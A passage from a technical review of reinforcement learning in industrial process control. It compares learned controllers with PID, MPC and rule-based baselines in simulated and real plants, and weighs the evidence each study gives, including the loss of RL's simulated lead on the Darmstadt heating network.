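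Their own method gives the network two outputs for each manipulated variable. The controller accumulates the second output over time and adds the total to the first output to get the signal it sends to the equipment. If this signal exceeds what the equipment can deliver, the controller reduces the accumulated total so that it doesn't keep growing while the equipment is at its limit.

Weber and colleagues tested this on simulations of a power inverter and an electric motor. When the inverter's load was constant, the best policy with an accumulator had an average error penalty of 0.0273, compared with 0.0528 for the best ordinary policy and 0.0276 for a tuned PI controller (PID without the derivative term). The accumulator therefore made RL perform about as well as PI control, which engineers have used for a century. The policy with an accumulator also handled sudden load changes slightly better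 than PI did.

These figures come from the best of 550 training runs for each method, after a search through more than 12,000 training settings. The accumulator removed the offset but made training less consistent, and some runs with it performed very badly. In the motor simulation, the typical policy with an accumulator was slightly worse than the typical one without, although the training settings came from the inverter and might not have suited the motor.

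The accumulator can also leave a lasting error, because it stops changing when the network's second output is zero, and that can happen when the error is not zero. If the network outputs zero at an error of 0.1 degrees, the temperature can settle 0.1 degrees away from its setpoint. A PID controller avoids this because it accumulates the measured error itself.

### RL as a tuner

Lawrence and colleagues avoided the problem by using a PID controller as the policy. They tested this on a physical two-tank rig in a Honeywell laboratory. A pump lifts water into the upper tank, and the water drains back into the lower one. One PID controller uses the error in the upper tank's level to set a desired flow, and a second adjusts the pump to deliver that flow. RL tuned only the level controller.

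This left four numbers to learn: the three PID gains and one that limits the integral term when the pump reaches its limit. A neural network estimated the long-term reward, and the algorithm used that estimate to determine which way to adjust the four numbers, but the network never controlled the pump. The result was an ordinary PID controller that could run on standard hardware.

The algorithm learned on the real tank, without a simulator or past data. The setpoint changed about every four minutes, for instance from 60 to 65 cm. With the initial gains, the level either overshot by roughly 40% or took about three and a half minutes to settle. Performance stopped improving after about ten setpoint changes, which took less than 40 minutes.

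| Tuning method | Accumulated absolute error | Overshoot | Settling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL, average of three runs | 39.3 | 6.4% | 127 s |
| SIMC, Skogestad's tuning formula | 47.7 | 7.8% | 215 s |
| Accutune III, Honeywell's auto-tuner | 54.1 | 9.1% | 160 s |

The comparison somewhat favours RL, because its reward penalised absolute error while the other methods have different aims. The commercial auto-tuner also finished in about ten minutes. An engineer who uses RL to avoid choosing gains still has to choose a reward, and that choice mattered a great deal. From the same initial gains, a reward based on squared error led to settings that overshot by 48% in robustness tests, compared with 7% for absolute error.

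Forty minutes would not be typical of a plant either. Ten setpoint changes on a loop that needs three hours to settle would take 30 hours, and the plant would have to accept whatever it produced in the meantime. Lawrence and colleagues also don't settle what a user should do when the algorithm fails to learn on a new process. They suggest training on past data or on many similar processes, so that less of the trial and error happens on the plant.

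To protect the rig, the software could switch to a set of gains known to be stable if the level strayed too far. *Stability-Preserving Automatic Tuning of PID Control with Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar fallback in simulation, restoring the original gains if the penalty accumulated during a run exceeds a multiple of a benchmark. This limits how long bad gains can act, but it doesn't prove that the new gains are stable, and it assumes that the old ones can still recover the process.

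### A network that changes the gains as it goes

Fixed gains suit a process that always runs near the same operating point. *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* describes a policy for processes whose operating point changes. At each step, a small neural network takes recent measurements and setpoints as input and outputs new PID gains. A built-in PID layer then calculates how far to move each manipulated variable. Because the layer calculates a change from the previous action, a sudden jump in the gains does not by itself make the manipulated variables jump.

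The researchers simulated a stirred reactor in which substance A turns into the product B, and B into an unwanted substance C. One PID loop adjusted the cooling temperature to control the concentration of B, and another adjusted the feed to control the volume. Training took about ten minutes on a laptop. The test included a setpoint below any in the training set. On a scale where zero is perfect, the combined policy scored −1.33, a PID controller with fixed gains −1.77, and a plain neural network −2.08. The researchers call the advantage over fixed PID marginal and say it might come from over-tuning the PID controller.

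In another test, the feed concentration changed without any sensor detecting it. The policy with a PID layer scored −1.38 and the plain network −1.76, which supports keeping PID feedback. The test didn't include a fixed PID controller, so it doesn't show whether the network improved on PID alone.

One test pushed the reactor close to its maximum concentration of B. Raising the cooling temperature increases B up to that maximum, but beyond it B turns into C faster than it forms, so the concentration falls. A controller that responds to low B by adding heat then lowers B further, adds more heat, and becomes unstable. This happened to both the fixed PID controller, which scored −6.81, and the learned policy, which scored −4.04. After further training that included the maximum, the policy learned to reduce its gain and scored −2.07. Keeping the PID structure therefore didn't guarantee stability.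 The policy had to be trained in the region where the effect of heat reverses, and engineers would have to know about that region in advance to include it in the simulator.

### Setpoints and recipes

Engineers can also use RL to choose which quantity a PI controller should hold constant. Zhuo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a cooled reactor whose feed temperature fluctuated and whose concentration was hard to measure. Their network estimates the best valve opening from the reactor and jacket temperatures. A PI controller then keeps the difference between the actual and estimated opening at zero.

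With RL, the average reward was −0.84, compared with −0.90 for an earlier method with the same structure and −3.23 for a PI controller that held a fixed jacket temperature. Most of the improvement came from choosing a better quantity to hold constant, and RL added a little. The PI controller was a weak baseline because its fixed temperature was optimal for only one feed temperature. Integral action removes the offset in the calculated difference, but the concentration can still be wrong if the network's estimate is wrong.

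In batch production, much of the operators' knowledge is in the recipe. A recipe for filling and emptying a tank might be to start the pump at a certain rate, wait until the level reaches a certain height, stop the pump and wait, then open the outlet by a certain amount. An expert chooses both the steps and the numbers. In *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control*, Dean Brandner and Sergio Lucia keep the expert's steps and let RL choose the numbers.

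They simulated an industrial polymerisation reactor with a three-phase recipe and 14 parameters, including feed rates, temperature setpoints and PID gains. Before each phase, the policy sets that phase's parameters based on the reactor's current state. PID controllers then run the phase. The policy makes 14 decisions per batch, while a policy that controlled the feed and cooling directly would have to make one at every time step.

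Recipe-based policies were much more reliable than policies that controlled the reactor directly. Brandner and Lucia trained 288 direct-control policies with different rewards and training settings. Only 58 finished all 50 test batches within five hours each, and only two of those violated limits in less than 5% of the recorded states. The better of the two violated limits in 1.54% of states and was slower than the hand-tuned recipe. The best recipe-based policies were on average more than an hour faster than the hand-tuned recipe and violated no limits in the test batches. MPC with a perfect model of the reactor was faster still.

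This is good evidence for keeping the recipe's structure when using RL. It is weaker evidence that RL beats a better-tuned recipe, because the baseline's values were reasonable but picked by hand rather than optimised. Comparing the policy with the best 14 fixed values, found by an ordinary search, would have shown how much it gained by adapting to each batch. There were no violations in the 50 simulated batches, but they could still occur, because the reward only penalises them.

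Some plants already have a controller that corrects each batch using the errors of the previous one. *Iterative Learning Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control* (2026) first trains the policy to follow that controller, which avoids the near-random behaviour of an untrained policy. The policy then learns to improve on the controller.

### The Industrial Benchmark

Companies rarely share plant data, so researchers often compare methods on a public simulation. *A Benchmark Environment Motivated by Industrial Control Problems* (Hein, Depeweg and colleagues, 2017) describes one such simulation, the Industrial Benchmark, which Siemens developed from its experience with gas and wind turbines. It combines difficulties that the developers had met in practice, such as delays, noise, hidden variables and conflicting goals, but does not model any particular machine.

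The controller adjusts three quantities between 0 and 100, called velocity, gain and shift. (This "gain" has nothing to do with a PID gain.) An outside load $p$, such as the power demanded from a turbine, also affects the process, but the controller can't change it. Operating cost and basic wear depend on velocity $v$ and gain $g$:

$$\text{cost} = \exp\!\left(\frac{2p+4v+2.5g}{100}\right), \qquad \text{wear} = \max\!\left(0,\ \frac{30000}{5v+100} - 0.01\,g^2\right)$$

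Raising velocity or gain reduces wear but increases cost. The effect on cost appears only after five to nine steps, and it is blurred and noisy. Shift adds a penalty that depends on its recent history, and the best strategy is to keep moving it back and forth around a point set by the load. The reward is the negative of the sum of observed consumption and three times the fatigue, where fatigue is basic wear amplified by random and hidden effects. The controller receives six quantities, although fully describing the state takes 20.

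In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) tested a hybrid of PID and RL on a considerably changed version of the benchmark. They work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing and funded the study. The original benchmark has no target for velocity, but their controller had to bring velocity from about 50 to a target of 70. The reward mainly penalised distance from that target, with small deductions for consumption and fatigue.

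Researchers trained three RL algorithms 50 times each. TD3 was the most successful. It trains two networks to estimate future reward and uses the lower estimate to avoid overestimating it. Its best policy scored −204.92, but its 50 runs fell into two groups, one that solved the task and one that failed badly. One of the failed policies drove velocity to 100. A plant would face the consistency problem again, because the same algorithm with the same settings can produce a good controller or a useless one, depending on the random start.

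Gu and colleagues noticed that the best policy always lowered gain and raised shift. They built these two constant actions into their hybrid, which is about the simplest way to turn a learned policy into a rule, and let a retuned PI controller handle velocity. The hybrid scored −203.46, level with the best TD3 policy, while a PI controller that left gain and shift alone scored −291.56. The hybrid also no longer depended on a lucky training run.

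The result supports the hybrid over direct RL, but it is weaker evidence on whether RL was necessary. Each action in the benchmark changes the current settings by some amount, so the constant actions drive gain to 0 and shift to 100 within about nine steps. Low gain helps because, according to the formulas, lowering it from 50 to 0 at a load and velocity of 70 cuts the operating cost from 233 to 67 and adds only 25 units of basic wear. An engineer could have found this by trying a few values. Testing five values each of gain and shift, with the same 100 PI settings for every pair, would take 500,000 simulation steps, compared with 1.75 million for the 50 TD3 runs.

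The shift of 100 may not be a good choice. According to Hein and colleagues, the best constant values of shift lie in a narrow band that depends on the load. At a load of 70, their equations give a band of about 55 to 61. Moving shift back and forth at the right rhythm works better than any constant. How to move it depends on the changing state of the process, which RL could learn to respond to but a search for two constants could not.

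## Comparing learned controllers with rules in simulation

Simulation is the easiest place to compare a learned controller with a heuristic, because researchers can test both on the same feed and upsets without risking equipment. In some studies a few lines of hand-written logic beat every neural network tested, while in others RL beats a tuned PID controller or a scheduling rule. Much of the difference comes from how long the algorithm trained, how good the rule was and what the simulator left out.

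### A recycling plant run by two rules

*Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) simulates the last stages of a waste-sorting plant. A belt carries mixed material, in random proportions, to a sorting machine that distributes it among five containers. Two presses turn the contents into bales. At each time step, the controller chooses one of two sensor modes for the sorter, each of which improves accuracy for certain materials. It also decides whether to start a press, and on which container.

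The sorting reward depends on how far the purity of the containers is above or below its thresholds. One part of the pressing reward grows with the amount of material in the containers, and the other applies only when a press starts. Pressing a whole number of bales earns the highest reward, and pressing one and a half bales brings a penalty.

Two rules served as the main baseline. The sorter uses the mode that helps the most abundant material group on the belt, and a press that becomes free takes the fullest container. Neither rule accounts for later effects. The pressing rule also doesn't depend on whether the container holds a whole number of bales, so an engineer could probably improve it.

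The learned controllers used PPO in three arrangements. In the first, a network chose the sorting mode and the old rule ran the presses. The second added a separate network for the presses, which trained after the sorting network so that it could adapt to a sorter that no longer changed. The third used a single network for both decisions. It had 22 actions, each pairing one of two sorting modes with one of 11 press actions, which were waiting or using either of two presses on any of five containers.

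Each controller then ran on ten new input sequences of 200 steps. The rules had a high positive total score. All three learned arrangements scored well below zero, although they beat random actions. Of the three, the pair of networks did best and the single network did worst.

### What action masking changes

Many of the 22 actions are impossible at a given moment, because a busy press can't start again. Without masking, the simulator ignored such an action and the time step passed with nothing pressed. This slows learning, because when both presses are busy, all 11 press actions have the same effect and the reward doesn't distinguish between them.

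Action masking blocks invalid actions before the policy chooses. The network scores every action, and the software converts the scores into probabilities. The mask sets the probability of each invalid action to zero and scales up the others so they add up to one. If one press is busy, the mask removes the five actions that would start it, and six press actions remain.

Masking improved all the learned controllers considerably. The pair of networks and the single network both reached positive totals, with the single network slightly ahead, but the rules still had the highest total.

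The learned sorter also improved, which is odd because it only chooses between two modes, and the paper describes no situation in which either is invalid. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from chance differences between training runs.

Masking brings hand-designed logic back into the learned controller. The PLC on a real line already stops anyone from starting a busy press, and a mask applies the same condition to the policy. Masking works only if engineers can list the invalid actions, and the algorithm must still learn to avoid actions that are possible but poor, such as pressing one and a half bales.

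### How far the result reaches

The agents trained for 100,000 steps, or 500 runs of 200 steps, which Maus and his co-authors call relatively few. The networks were also small, with two layers of 32 neurons, but their size is unlikely to explain why the agents did worse than the rule. Even a network with no hidden layers could represent the pressing rule by giving each press action a score proportional to the container's fill level, so the difficulty was in finding such a policy.

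All the training runs used the same random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. The ten test sequences show how a finished policy handles different incoming material, but not whether training with another seed would produce a similar policy. Gu and colleagues were also concerned about reliability, so they passed the settings that RL found on the Industrial Benchmark to a PID controller.

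The simulator also had no sensor noise. Noise would sometimes make the pressing rule choose the wrong container, but it would make learning harder too, so it could shift the ranking in either direction.

*ContainerGym* (Pendyala, Dettmer and colleagues, 2023), an earlier benchmark from the same university, simulated only the containers and presses, with filling rates estimated from plant data. Each container has an ideal volume for emptying, and an overflow stops the plant. The researchers trained 15 policies per algorithm for 2 million steps with five containers and 5 million with 11, much longer than in the later work.

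The hardest version for a press operator has many containers sharing two presses. In the easiest version, every container has a press available, so the best policy is to empty each container at its ideal volume, but none of the three algorithms learned to do this. A naive rule that empties a container within one unit of its ideal volume came close to the best policy, with about 90% of its positive rewards at least 0.75 out of a possible 1. PPO emptied containers far too often, in more than 30% of its actions compared with 17.4% for the rule. The paper compares the quality of individual emptyings and doesn't give the rule's total reward.

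Training for 20 to 50 times as long didn't remove the problem, though the algorithms ran on default settings. Pendyala and colleagues suspect that learning to wait is hard. For example, if a container takes 60 steps to reach its ideal volume and an untrained policy empties it with 5% probability at each step, the policy will wait long enough in only about 5% of attempts, so it rarely receives the large reward. If each step lasts twice as long, the container needs 30 steps and the chance rises to 21%. In the tests with five containers and two presses, doubling the step from 60 to 120 seconds raised the median PPO score from 29.9 to 49.8.

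The rule also included the ideal volumes, which the algorithms had to learn. Maus and his co-authors similarly suggest that their rules for the recycling plant may suit the environment unusually well. The comparison can still be fair if the operators of a real plant know the ideal volumes, but the rules might lose their advantage in a plant where nobody knows them.

In later work on the container problem, *Solving a Real-World Optimization Problem Using Proximal Policy Optimization with Curriculum Learning* (2024) combined a redesigned reward with a curriculum, in which training starts on easier versions of the task. *Curriculum RL meets Monte Carlo Planning* (2025) reports that such a curriculum reduced early overflows. It also adds a "collision model" to the trained policy, presumably to predict when several containers will need a press at once. Neither the naive rule nor any of the original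 policies accounted for these conflicts, so both kinds of controller could be improved.

### A learned sorter that beats the rule

*SortingEnv* (Maus, Zengeler and Glasmachers, 2025) covers the other half of the recycling plant. It compares three RL algorithms with a rule for setting belt speed and, in a more advanced version, the sorting mode. A follow-up, *Evolutionary Warm-Starts for Reinforcement Learning in Industrial Continuous Control* (Maus, Frank and Glasmachers, 2026), reduces the sorting task to one continuous decision, which is how much material the controller feeds into the sorter. More material raises throughput but lowers sorting accuracy.

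The network size and the 100,000 training steps were the same as before. This time RL performed better, but only after it had learned from examples.

| Controller | Mean total reward, 20 tests |
|---|---|
| Random input | −92.5 |
| Rule that reacts to the process | −46.2 |
| Constant input of 0.5 | −46.0 |
| Constant input of 0.1 | −30.0 |
| PPO, best version saved during training | −42.5 |
| PPO, end of training | −142.0 |
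| PPO with examples, end of training | −14.9 |
| Schedule computed with the future feed known | −8.8 |

At its best point in training, ordinary PPO slightly outperformed the rule, but it then deteriorated until it did worse than random input. An engineer who installed the last version would have had a much worse controller than one who tested the saved versions and kept the best.

The constant input of 0.1 beat both the rule and ordinary PPO because the reward favors purity over throughput. Going from no throughput to full throughput adds 0.5 per step, but letting the purity of one material fall from its threshold to 5% below it subtracts 0.51. A low, steady feed therefore scores well, although a plant manager might object to the lost output. The researchers tested only three constants (the third, an input of 1.0, scored −163.2), so another value might have scored higher.

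The examples came from an evolution strategy, which generates many candidate feeding schedules, keeps the better ones and generates new candidates near them. It needed the future feed as input, so a plant could not use it as a controller. The network was first trained to imitate 100 of these schedules and then trained further with normal PPO.

Preparing the 100 examples could take 4.8 million simulation steps, 48 times as many as the PPO training itself. Each example can require up to 30 generations of 16 candidate schedules, with 100 steps per schedule. Ordinary PPO didn't get that much extra training, and nobody put comparable effort into the rule. The result is therefore good evidence that examples help RL, but weaker evidence of how much RL improves on a carefully designed rule.

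### PC-Gym and the perfect controller

A rule may be a weak baseline, so some researchers compare RL with the best performance they can compute. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024) does this for four simulated processes: a cooled stirred reactor, a five-stage extraction column, a crystalliser, and four connected water tanks with two pumps. Its baseline, the "oracle", is an MPC with the simulator's exact equations, the exact state of the process and perfect knowledge of future disturbances.

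They trained PPO, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG) for 50,000 steps each, with default settings and one seed. SAC rewards a policy for keeping some randomness in its actions, which encourages exploration. DDPG learns a single action for each state and adds noise during training.

The optimality gap is the distance between a policy $\pi$ and the oracle $\pi_o$:

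$$\hat{\Delta}(\pi) = \tilde{J}(\pi_o) - \tilde{J}(\pi)$$

Here $\tilde{J}$ is the median total reward over repeated runs, scaled to be comparable across processes. A gap of zero means the policy performed as well as the oracle. The table gives the gap for each algorithm, with the spread across runs in brackets.

| Process | DDPG | SAC | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stirred reactor | 0.008 (0.0013) | 0.014 (0.0035) | 0.016 (0.0022) |
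| Extraction column | 0.019 (0.0021) | 0.002 (0.0001) | 0.474 (0.0053) |
| Crystalliser | 0.304 (0.009) | 0.246 (0.013) | 0.211 (0.007) |
| Four tanks | 0.950 (0.124) | 0.579 (0.115) | 0.743 (0.145) |

All three algorithms came close to the oracle on the reactor, and each performed best on at least one process. On the extraction column, SAC almost matched the oracle, while PPO stayed well away from the setpoint. The tanks were the hardest to control, and much of the error there was a steady offset that an integral term would have removed in a stable loop.

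The spread is the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance between each run's total reward and the median total reward. If five runs score −10, −11, −12, −14 and −30, the median is −12, the distances are 2, 1, 0, 2 and 18, and the spread is 2. It would still be 2 if the worst run had scored −300, so a small spread doesn't rule out an occasional very bad run.

These figures also come from repeated runs of one trained policy with different measurement noise. They show how consistently that policy behaves, but a second training run could produce a much better or worse one. For example, in ContainerGym with five containers, two presses and 60-second steps, the best of 15 policies trained with trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a predecessor of PPO, scored 37.4 and the median one 4.9. PPO's best score was similar, at 38.6, but its median was 29.9.

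The oracle knows future disturbances, which no plant does, so a gap to it doesn't show that RL is worse than a controller a plant could buy. PC-Gym's case studies include neither PID nor an MPC with an imperfect model, so they don't show whether RL would improve on a plant's current controller. The oracle also isn't always optimal. Its prediction horizon on the crystalliser was only two steps, so a better controller might exist, and RL's gap to the true optimum might be larger than the gap to the oracle.

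The PC-Gym team also tested how SAC and DDPG handle a disturbance on the reactor. During training, the inlet temperature jumped from 350 K to a random value between 330 and 370 K. SAC did better on disturbances within that range, with an average gap of 77 compared with 139 for DDPG (on a different scale from the table). When the team raised the inlet temperature to 375 K, only 5 K outside the range, SAC reacted too aggressively and caused a large spike in reactor temperature. Its gap rose to 525, compared with 408 for DDPG. Someone who tested only up to 370 K would therefore have chosen the wrong algorithm for a plant where 375 K can occur.

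Another test added a penalty for letting the reactor temperature leave the range of 321 to 327 K. The reported probability of a violation fell from 0.0727 to 0.0003. The paper's formula gives the share of runs with at least one violation, but the smallest nonzero share possible with 50 runs is 0.02. The 0.0003 does match one violation in 3,000 steps, the total for 50 runs of 60 steps each. If the figures count steps, the policy without the penalty violated the limits in about 7% of steps, and the share of runs with a violation could have been much higher.

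### Where RL does better

Some of RL's clearer wins over rules are in scheduling. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Production Scheduling in an Industry-Based Coating Scenario* (2026) compares PPO and deep Q-networks (DQN), an algorithm that estimates the future reward of each action, with two common rules for choosing the next product. One rule picks the product with the earliest due date, and the other picks the one that needs the least set-up time. The set-up rule works better with several products to choose from, so the researchers tested it with minimum queues of 0, 5, 10, 20 and 30.

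PPO had the best overall balance. The set-up rule with a minimum queue of five had a slightly lower weighted deviation, presumably from the due dates, but needed about 60% more set-up time. DQN had the lowest average deviation but left many more products unfinished. The rules got some tuning here, which makes PPO's result more convincing, but each rule still aims at only one of the goals. A scheduler could combine them by minimising set-up time until a due date is close, which would be a stronger baseline.

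RL also beat a tuned PID controller in *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (Berthelot, Preux and Akrour, 2026). The study trained SAC 100 times on each of several tasks, an unusually large number of runs, with a million steps per run. The PID controller reached 98% of SAC's average return on a four-tank system but only 80% on a simulated glass furnace, where SAC scored 5,406 out of a theoretical maximum of 5,760 and the PID controller scored about 4,320.

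The furnace is slow and has several interacting inputs and outputs, so a learned policy could plausibly gain more there than on the tanks. But the furnace result needs confirmation, because the paper is inconsistent about it. According to the abstract, no method that consulted the PID controller during training beat that controller on either task within a million steps, yet those methods all score close to SAC on the furnace.

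Berthelot and colleagues were mainly interested in those combined methods. One of them adds a limited learned correction to the PID controller's output. On the tanks it matched PID from the first evaluation, while other methods needed hundreds of thousands of steps, and it finished with 250 compared with 243 for SAC alone. The limit hurt performance on a simulated aircraft with a poor PID controller, where the policy needed larger corrections than the limit allowed. Another method, which lets the PID controller act during the first part of training, did best on the aircraft but was hurt most by a badly tuned PID controller.

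RL and MPC appear more evenly matched when the MPC is realistic. *Digital Twin and Smart Automation for Bitumen Extraction Process* (Soesanto, 2024) simulated a vessel that separates bitumen from oil sands, using a model fitted to industrial data. The MPC's control fluctuated because its simplified model didn't exactly match the simulated plant. RL performed about as well with smaller control movements and computed its actions ten times faster.

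Preparing the RL controller before training it on the simulated plant reduced the number of trips, events in which the process crosses a limit and has to stop. Compared with training directly on the simulated plant, imitating the MPC first cut trips by a factor of 8, and pretraining on a simpler simulator cut them by a factor of 27. Soesanto reports a clearer advantage when RL chose setpoints and selected which MPC model to use, but left the control itself to MPC. This combination recovered more bitumen than existing operating strategies.

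Results on small problems may not carry over to whole plants. *LineFlow* (2025), a simulator for production lines, includes simplified tasks with known optimal solutions. Reinforcement learning came close to the optimum on these tasks but had serious difficulties on lines of industrial size.

### Checking for room to improve before training

A plant may be able to find out whether RL is worth trying without training it. Schulte, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2026), in *To Learn or Not to Learn*, start by running two MPC controllers in simulation. One uses the available model and assumes no disturbances, and the other knows every disturbance in advance. Their costs are $c_{\text{nom}}$ and $c_*$, and the average of

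$$1 - \frac{c_*}{c_{\text{nom}}}$$

over many simulated runs is the "knowledge advantage". If the ordinary MPC costs 100 and the all-knowing one 96, the result is 0.04. Better knowledge of the process could then save at most about 4%, which would rarely justify an RL project.

If the advantage is large, the next step is to examine the model's prediction errors. Suppose the model always predicts too low a temperature when a valve is more than half open. A learning algorithm could correct for this error because the controller can observe the valve's position. If the errors look random whatever the state and the action, there is probably little to learn. On several benchmarks, the test identified problems where RL brought no measurable improvement, up to 21 times faster than training RL. Schulte and colleagues cite earlier work on adaptive cruise control that fits this approach, in which RL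 beat MPC when the model was badly wrong and performed similarly when the errors were small.

A plant without MPC could make the same calculation with its existing rule. In the cooling plant of Zhao and colleagues, perfect knowledge would have cut the tuned rule's cost by another 12%, but their better RL policy cut it by less than 2%. A large knowledge advantage shows that there is room for improvement, but RL may achieve only a small part of it.

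### A checklist for simulated comparisons

Five questions help to decide how much weight a simulated comparison deserves.

- Did the baseline get as much tuning as the learned controller? Count the simulation runs spent on each side, including any that produced examples or searched for training settings. The comparison should include the best constant action and the best simple rule that an ordinary search can find.

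- How many times did the researchers train the policy? If one training run in five fails, a study with a single run has an 80% chance of missing the problem. With 15 runs the chance falls to about 4%. The median policy shows what a plant should expect from one attempt, and the best policy shows what it could get by training many and testing them all.

- Which disturbances did the controllers face? Both sides need the same noise, delays and upsets, and some of these should lie outside the range used in training. An oracle that knows the disturbances in advance should appear as a limit, next to a controller that the plant could really install.

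- What happened in the worst run? Look for the highest temperature, the longest violation and the number of runs with any violation at all. An average, or a median absolute deviation, can hide all three.

- Who wrote the simulator? In the recycling study the same group designed the process, the reward and the rules. This is common and doesn't imply bias, but a choice made for convenience can favour either side. A simulator fitted to plant data gives stronger evidence, especially if someone other than the controller's designers built it and checked it on data they hadn't used for fitting.

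## Why results in simulation shrink on real equipment

A learned controller that outperforms hand-designed rules in simulation can still do worse than them on the plant. Few studies have tested this directly, but Lademann and colleagues compared the same RL and rule-based controllers in a simulator and on the heating network of the ETA Research Factory in Darmstadt. RL cut operating costs by 18% in the simulator, but on the real network it cost about 4% more than the rules and left the water colder.

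### The Darmstadt network

The network's two combined heat and power units make heat and electricity. The factory uses the electricity or feeds it into the grid, so running a unit pays best when electricity is expensive. The controller can charge and discharge an insulated tank, the "active storage", to keep heat for later, but it can't control the buffer tank directly.

RL made four decisions every three minutes. The two heat and power units and the boiler could each be off or run at one of two fixed setpoints, and the active storage could charge, discharge or idle, which gives $3^4 = 81$ combinations. The engineers derived these options from the rules. This made operation more stable but excluded setpoints that might have worked better. An action mask kept the heat and power units running for at least three hours once they started.

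The policy received three temperatures from each tank, the current heat demand, the factory's other electricity use, energy prices, the operating mode, and which units were running and for how long. It received no forecasts. In simplified form, the reward was

$$r = -\left(C + w_T\,\Delta T + w_s\,n + w_m\,m\right)$$

where $C$ is the cost of electricity, gas and maintenance, $\Delta T$ the temperature deviation, $n$ the number of units switched on, and $m$ any violation of the minimum running time. A further penalty applied when a training episode ended early. Only $C$ is in money. The engineers set the weights $w$ by using the rule-based controller as a reference, so that the penalties had a realistic size next to the energy bill.

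PPO trained in week-long episodes of 3,360 decisions. The simulator modelled the tanks and heat sources as well as the PLC's own logic.

### What happened on the real network

In the simulator, both controllers ran through the same 90 days from the same starting state. On the real network, each ran for three days with the same heat demand, operating modes and other electricity use, but from different starting states.

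| Measure | Rules, simulated | RL, simulated | Rules, real | RL, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost, ct/kWh (lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Temperature shortfall, K (lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency, % (higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Wear, as mean running time in hours (higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ emissions, g/kWh (lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
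| Total reward (higher is better) | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

In the simulator, RL did better on everything except wear. Units ran for a mean of 4.4 hours per start under RL and 15.6 under the rules, so RL started them about 3.5 times as often per hour of operation. The 4.4-hour mean is still above the manufacturer's minimum of three hours, but whether RL was ahead overall depends on what each start costs. If the network supplies 100 kWh for each hour a unit runs, RL saves €160 over 100 running hours but makes about 23 starts instead of 6. The extra starts cancel that saving if each one costs more than about €10 in wear, on top of the maintenance already included in the operating costs.

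On the real network, RL did worse on cost, temperature and running time, the quantities in the reward, so no choice of reward weights would have put it ahead. CO₂ emissions were 1.4% lower with RL, but the reward had no term for them.

Nearly all of RL's 202-point deficit must come from penalties, chiefly for low temperature. Because penalties can only lower a score, the rules' operating costs account for at most 95 points, and a 4% increase in those costs is less than 4 points. A smaller weight on temperature would have narrowed the gap without reversing it.

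Three days is too short to establish a 4% difference in cost. A 5,000-litre tank that starts 10 degrees warmer holds an extra 58 kWh. If the network supplied 50 kW on average, that would be 1.6% of the heat supplied over three days, but only 0.05% over 90 days. The wear figure is even less certain. RL never started the second heat and power unit, so if the figure covers only heat and power units, the 10.8 hours is an average of at most six runs.

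The simulated and real results also cover different periods. Simulating the policy on the same three days would have shown how much of its lead disappeared because of the equipment and how much because of prices and demand on those days. The temperature shortfall is better evidence of a transfer problem, because it was 1.1 K for the rules in both settings but rose from 0.9 to 3.5 K for RL. The rules may also have produced part of RL's result, since the fallback could return control to them. Lademann and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

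This is also a single research site, and it has more sensors than most plants. The same team has tested two other controllers on the network, MPC and a market-based controller whose units bid against each other. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) published the data from those runs in *Supplementary Material*.

### Why the lead disappeared

The policy behaved much the same in both settings. It kept the active storage on all the time, often switched it between charging and discharging, and left the second heat and power unit off. This steadied the temperature but made little use of changing electricity prices. The policy also behaved nothing like the rules, which could make operators less willing to accept it.

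Lademann and colleagues blame missing forecasts, the reward weights combined with delayed savings, and a discount factor that gave later savings too little weight. Forecasts would be the easiest to add. The factory's tariff follows the day-ahead market, so the policy could have received the next day's prices. Heat demand is harder to predict because it depends on production.

But the policy had the same handicaps in simulation and still beat the rules there. These handicaps explain why it made poor use of the storage, but they explain much less of why it lost its lead on the real network. Model error is a more likely cause of the lost lead.

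*Framework for the Development and Sim2Real Transfer of Control Strategies*, by Lademann, Clement and colleagues, describes an earlier model of the network that had errors of −13.3% for electricity and −11.6% for gas over 24 hours. The model used to train the policy had roughly half the error on both. But these smaller errors are for two-day totals, which can hide mistakes in timing. A model that is 10% too high on Monday and 10% too low on Tuesday can have a two-day error of zero, yet a storage controller depends on accurate predictions for each day. The team also validated the earlier model while the conventional rules controlled the network. Such a test barely covers the conditions that arise when a policy constantly switches the storage.

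Training increases the effect of simulator error because it selects policies by their simulated score. Suppose ten policies would cost the same to run on the plant, and the simulator misjudges each one's cost by a random error with a standard deviation of 5%. On average, the policy that looks best will look 7.7% cheaper than it is. With 100 policies, it will look 12.5% cheaper. RL compares far more than 100, although similar policies share much of the same error. Hand-designed rules don't get this advantage unless someone has tuned them in the simulator.

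The problem is worse because the sensors don't fully measure the state of the storage. Suppose the three thermometers in a tank read 75 °C at the top, 75 °C in the middle and 40 °C at the bottom. The boundary between hot and cold water could be anywhere in the lower half, so the tank could be just over half full of hot water or almost completely full. The policy had the same three readings in the simulator, where it could learn which fill level usually went with them. If the real tank mixes differently, its estimate will be wrong.

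Simulators also leave out details of real equipment. *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control* (2023) adds RL to a proportional controller on a pair of water tanks. Its simulator omits overflow from the upper tank, which on the real equipment can spill partly into the lower one. The real sensors also give noisy voltages instead of water levels. For *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026), researchers trained policies in a simulator without communication delays, then moved them to one with delays. After the move, the policies succeeded noticeably less often when the task demanded high precision, but a controller that searched for new actions as it ran did not get worse. The researchers think the delays were partly responsible, along with differences in what the two kinds of controller optimised.

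### What a better simulator costs

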